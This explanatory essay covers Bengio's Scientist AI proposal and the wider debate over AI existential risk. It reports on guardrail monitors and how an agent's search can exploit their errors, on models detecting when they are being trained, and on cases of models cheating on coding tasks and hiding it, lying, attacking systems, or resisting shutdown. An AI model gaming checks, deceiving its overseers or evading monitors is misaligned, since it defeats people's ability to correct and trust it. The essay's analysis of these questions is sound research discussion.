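The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a system that cannot act will be a poor scientist. Data may show that two things occur together without showing which causes the other, or whether something else causes both. Scientists often settle such questions by intervening, and the post predicts that laboratories that let their AI explore will stay ahead. One reader replied that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, for example that causes usually come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's writer answered that this would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

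The data can also include the results of past experiments, so the predictor would not have to rely on correlations alone. Bengio proposes asking the predictor which new experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and having the guardrail check that it is safe. People or a separate agent would then carry it out. This would work well for a drug trial that takes months anyway, but in software, an agent that learns by trying thousands of actions an hour would have a large advantage.

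The post also objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. Armstrong made the same argument about tools in general. The predictor only estimates probabilities, but the explainer could propose such a plan. The scaffold would then have to detect danger in the plan as well as in the answer.

### Evidence, cost and speed

LawZero has not yet shown that the design works in practice. As of 25 November 2026, its *Research* page listed no test of a trained Scientist AI. The one experimental paper on the page studies existing language models and provides no evidence about whether Scientist AI would be honest. The researchers masked some of a model's activations at one sentence of a text, or added random noise to them. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the altered sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of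 these disruptions in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained.

Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model on the new data and objective, and measure whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues. The second approach is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires a network with random initial settings. The effect of fine-tuning on ability is also hard to measure. LawZero found that most open models score lower on benchmarks after almost any fine-tuning. Bengio attributes this to earlier training that fitted the models too closely to the tests.

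Money is another obstacle. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, while a model that could compete with the best would cost billions, according to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Bengio. Bengio hopes that governments will provide hundreds of millions and that a successful demonstration will persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest. He expects training to cost about as much as it does with current methods, because it can use the same kinds of network and the same raw text. A company that used Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would need roughly twice the computing power, though Bengio thinks a specialised monitor could be smaller.

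Wiblin reports that critics fear the design will arrive too late. Bengio said LawZero needs to speed up its engineering and strengthen its demonstration within a year or two. METR found that the length of task agents can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years. Bengio accepts the risk of being late and argues that the stakes justify trying several approaches at once. He also thinks better reasoning could make Scientist AI more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would have a strong reason to invest in the design. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

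Using the predictor as a monitor is the part of the plan best suited to this timetable. The monitor could be useful before it was as capable as the agents it checked, and its different training would make it less likely to share their faults. But Bengio acknowledges that a much more capable agent could find loopholes in the monitor.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio now intends to build an agent as well. He told 80,000 Hours that his earlier presentations had put too much emphasis on the non-agentic predictor, when the world wants agents. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to both achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal, and the system would choose an action based on those estimates. People would supply the goals in code that they can inspect, so Scientist AI would become a way to build task goals on purpose while keeping unintended ones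 out.

The danger is that searching through many actions can find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose that an agent considers 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail wrongly approves each with a probability of one in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

When an agent uses the predictor to choose its actions, the predictor's errors do not need to be coordinated to be dangerous, because the agent's search finds the error that matters. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare therefore does not automatically extend to such an agent.

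Bengio responds that the predictor would estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the system would reject actions it was too uncertain about. Developers would also train the planner and the guardrail together, as one network answering different questions, to keep the planner from learning to exploit the guardrail's weak points. He says the same kind of mathematics can give this agent similar guarantees, but the July 2026 paper does not include that proof. LawZero describes agents as a subject of current research.

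The paper also warns against training the predictor itself on feedback from its own interactions with the world, because this would bring back the pressure towards unintended goals. Bengio's agent would instead learn from records of what other agents have done. It is unclear whether this would let it match agents that learn from their own attempts.

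## How far the answer explains the split over AI risk

Bengio is one of the best-known pessimists about AI, yet he now plans to build agents. The spread of agents has not brought optimists and pessimists much closer together, as it should have if they disagreed mainly about whether AI would pursue goals. The case for serious danger also needs several other premises, and people who agree about agents can disagree about those.

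### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability in a 2021 draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The AI also makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understands how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Carlsmith avoided assuming that this AI maximises a utility function, so the objections to the coherence argument don't directly affect the estimate.

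Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column shows what the total would be if Carlsmith had been certain of the premise in that row and kept his other probabilities the same.

| Premise | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planners become possible and affordable by 2070 | 0.65 | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 6.4% |
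| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 0.40 | 12.8% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and do enormous damage | 0.65 | 7.9% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.4% |

Carlsmith's total was

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

The second premise concerns whether developers will want agents. Someone who thinks they will mostly prefer tools might lower it to 0.2, which cuts the total to about 1.3%. Someone certain that they will want agents gets 6.4%. Doubting this premise can therefore make a person much more optimistic, but being certain of it adds little more than one percentage point. Doubling both 0.40 estimates, which concern alignment and humanity's ability to respond, brings the total to about 21%.

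The multiplication doesn't require the premises to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Changing one probability without changing the others is harder to justify. If companies want agents mainly because agents have proved easy to control, a higher second probability should come with a lower third one.

Goals also matter to more than one premise of the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) words its version of the fourth premise as a claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. Suppose everyone builds agents, but nearly all of them have only short task goals. The second number is then 1, the fourth might be 0.1, and the total is about 1%, lower than the estimate of the person who expected mostly tools.

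In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk to more than 10%. Greater confidence that developers would want agents can't explain the increase by itself, since even certainty about that would have raised the estimate only to 6.4%.

### Agreement about agents, disagreement about danger

Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared their views in November 2021. Shah agreed emphatically that plans with a large effect on the world require reasoning about consequences, that developers will build AI that reasons this way, and that this is a major source of danger. He was still much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, because he thought partial safeguards might work for long enough to matter, the AI's planning might turn out to serve reasonably good goals without much special effort, and developers might agree to avoid the riskiest projects.

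One such safeguard was to use the AI only as a tool. Shah thought that only a very complicated plan could lead people to extinction without their noticing. Yudkowsky again doubted that people could check a powerful plan, and thought that one weak enough to be harmless would not help much. His pessimism therefore didn't depend on AI acting by itself, and he preferred to drop the word "agent" when people got stuck on it. A reader of Shah's earlier essays was about equally pessimistic about AI with and without goals, reasoning that systems without goals would struggle to match the advantages of systems with them.

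In If Anyone Builds It (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely most on something like Carlsmith's third premise. They argue that developers grow AI through training and cannot choose what it ends up pursuing. Their example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, hid the cheating in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic wanted this. Bengio shares the worry about training but thinks developers can avoid the problem by training a predictor differently.

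Katja Grace questioned the whole argument for AI catastrophe in a 2022 essay. One objection was that "goal-directed" can mean very different things. Businesses have a reason to want AI that pursues aims about as loosely and inconsistently as people do, but the argument may need something closer to a single-minded maximiser. Even if a system's goals were coherent, they might be too local or short-term to make taking over the world worthwhile, or its values might be close enough to ours to avoid catastrophe. Grace also doubted that agents would greatly outperform people who used good tools.

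Grace's most memorable objection was that the argument seems to imply that companies would take control of the world from humanity, which they have not done. A large company pursues goals, can do things no individual can, and does not aim at human welfare. The usual reply is that companies consist of people, who work at human speed and can refuse orders or report crimes. A company made up of a million copies of one AI model would not have those limits. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from whether AI has goals to how fast it acts and who can stop it.

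Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's position doesn't depend on AI remaining a tool either. They reject the counting argument for scheming and expect training to give developers much more influence over AI's behaviour than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are optimistic for a different reason. In November 2026 they called AI transformative and took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they argued that the speed of its effects would depend on how fast people and organisations change. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. Their argument mostly concerns Carlsmith's fifth premise, about whether a problem would grow until people could no longer respond.

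*Prospect* contrasted Narayanan and Kapoor's paper *AI as Normal Technology* with the warnings of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that people were catching AI models telling blatant lies, against their instructions and the purpose of their training. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still be optimistic, because the harm a dishonest agent does also depends on what it can access and who is checking it.

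### Forecasters look for what divides them

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find the source of the split by having the two sides work together. Their employer, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly a year or two ahead. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

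For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk.

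Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also used the same form of argument. Sceptics said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while a concerned participant replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these questions and about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how it would change their forecast of catastrophe.

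The closest any question came to whether AI would be an agent was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. It was the best question for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

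Answering even the best question would do little to settle the disagreement. In a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake forecast a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and a concerned participant called Yael forecast 22.9% (both names are aliases). If METR found these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. On average, weighting each result by how likely the pair thought it was, the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

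Part of the reason is that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because a one in ten chance of 1% already averages out to 0.1%. Questions that end in 2030 also don't cover the 70 years until 2100, in which almost anything could happen.

Other questions about goals did no better. Four published examples of AI models pursuing instrumental goals would not have changed the median forecast in either group. One concerned participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce. The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Shah and Soares, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

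### Dangerous goals and the time they take

Goals play a larger role in the participants' longer-term forecasts. The median concerned participant put the chance of AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. The two groups therefore disagreed most about scenarios in which AI itself was the danger.

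Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the likelihood of dangerous goals was one of the main sources of disagreement. The others were how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what goals these systems would have.

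Sceptics used the counting argument in reverse, arguing that human extinction would serve only a small part of all possible goals. They also thought that deception and violence have serious drawbacks and that AI trained on human data would probably learn human values. Concerned participants answered that even a limited goal can give an AI reasons to gain resources, and that someone will eventually build a system with an unlimited goal. An AI that is safe only because it can do very little would be unable to stop a much more capable one.

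Some sceptics expected AI to remain more like a tool. Others expected agents that people or other AI systems would keep under control, or powerful AI that nobody would deploy widely. One sceptic, Gus, put the chance that superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, yet no sceptic's final forecast of catastrophe was above 2%, so Gus must have expected other obstacles to catastrophe as well.

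Carlsmith's numbers support a similar conclusion. Lowering the 5% estimate to the sceptics' 0.12% by changing only the second premise would require putting the chance of strong incentives to build agents at about 2%. The comparison is rough because Carlsmith used a different date and a different definition of catastrophe. But anyone defending a 2% estimate in 2026 would have to explain why so many companies are selling agents.

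Differences in expected timing explained more of the gap. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme outcomes, such as the loss of half the population, the median estimate of the risk was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among sceptics. Sceptics were slightly more worried about human misuse of AI, which does not require the AI to have goals. They gave a 4% chance that misuse would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, compared with 2% for the concerned group.

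The study was small, and the researchers chose participants for their opposing views, so its results are better evidence of how the two camps reason than of how common each view is.

### Since agents spread

Later surveys suggest that both experts and superforecasters now expect AI to be more important than they did before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, so the gap between them roughly halved.

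About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, so expecting AI to matter more did not make most of them pessimists.

The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance by 2050, and the median expert gave it 62%. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI with a standing goal.

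Experts also estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median was 2% if AI progressed slowly, becoming a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if it progressed rapidly, matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The assistant sounds more like a tool, but it is also much less capable, so the fivefold difference doesn't measure the effect of agency.

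None of this shows that agents changed anyone's mind. The surveys had no questions about agency, and the panels did not repeat the 2023 study. Neither camp's forecasting record makes it much more trustworthy than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that experts and superforecasters made in 2022. On 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

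### From having goals to giving them up

Now that AI agents are widely used, disagreements about the danger are more likely to be about how broad an AI's goals are, how long they last and whether people can correct them than about whether AI will have goals.

The 2023 study already showed signs of this change. Participants forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Such growth would presumably require AI to do a great deal of work without step-by-step approval. Ten of the 22 said it would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

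The participants also disagreed about what it would mean if METR found that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Several concerned participants said this would make them *less* worried, because it would show that testers could discover such abilities in time, and it might lead governments to act.

Optimists and pessimists can have the same disagreement about the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. An optimist can stress that the models showed no sign of a goal beyond the exercise, while a pessimist can stress that the goal of completing the task was enough to do the damage. They could settle more of the disagreement by giving an agent a long assignment, cancelling the assignment halfway through, and seeing whether the agent stops when it has something to gain by continuing. For the test to work, the agent would have to believe that the situation was real.
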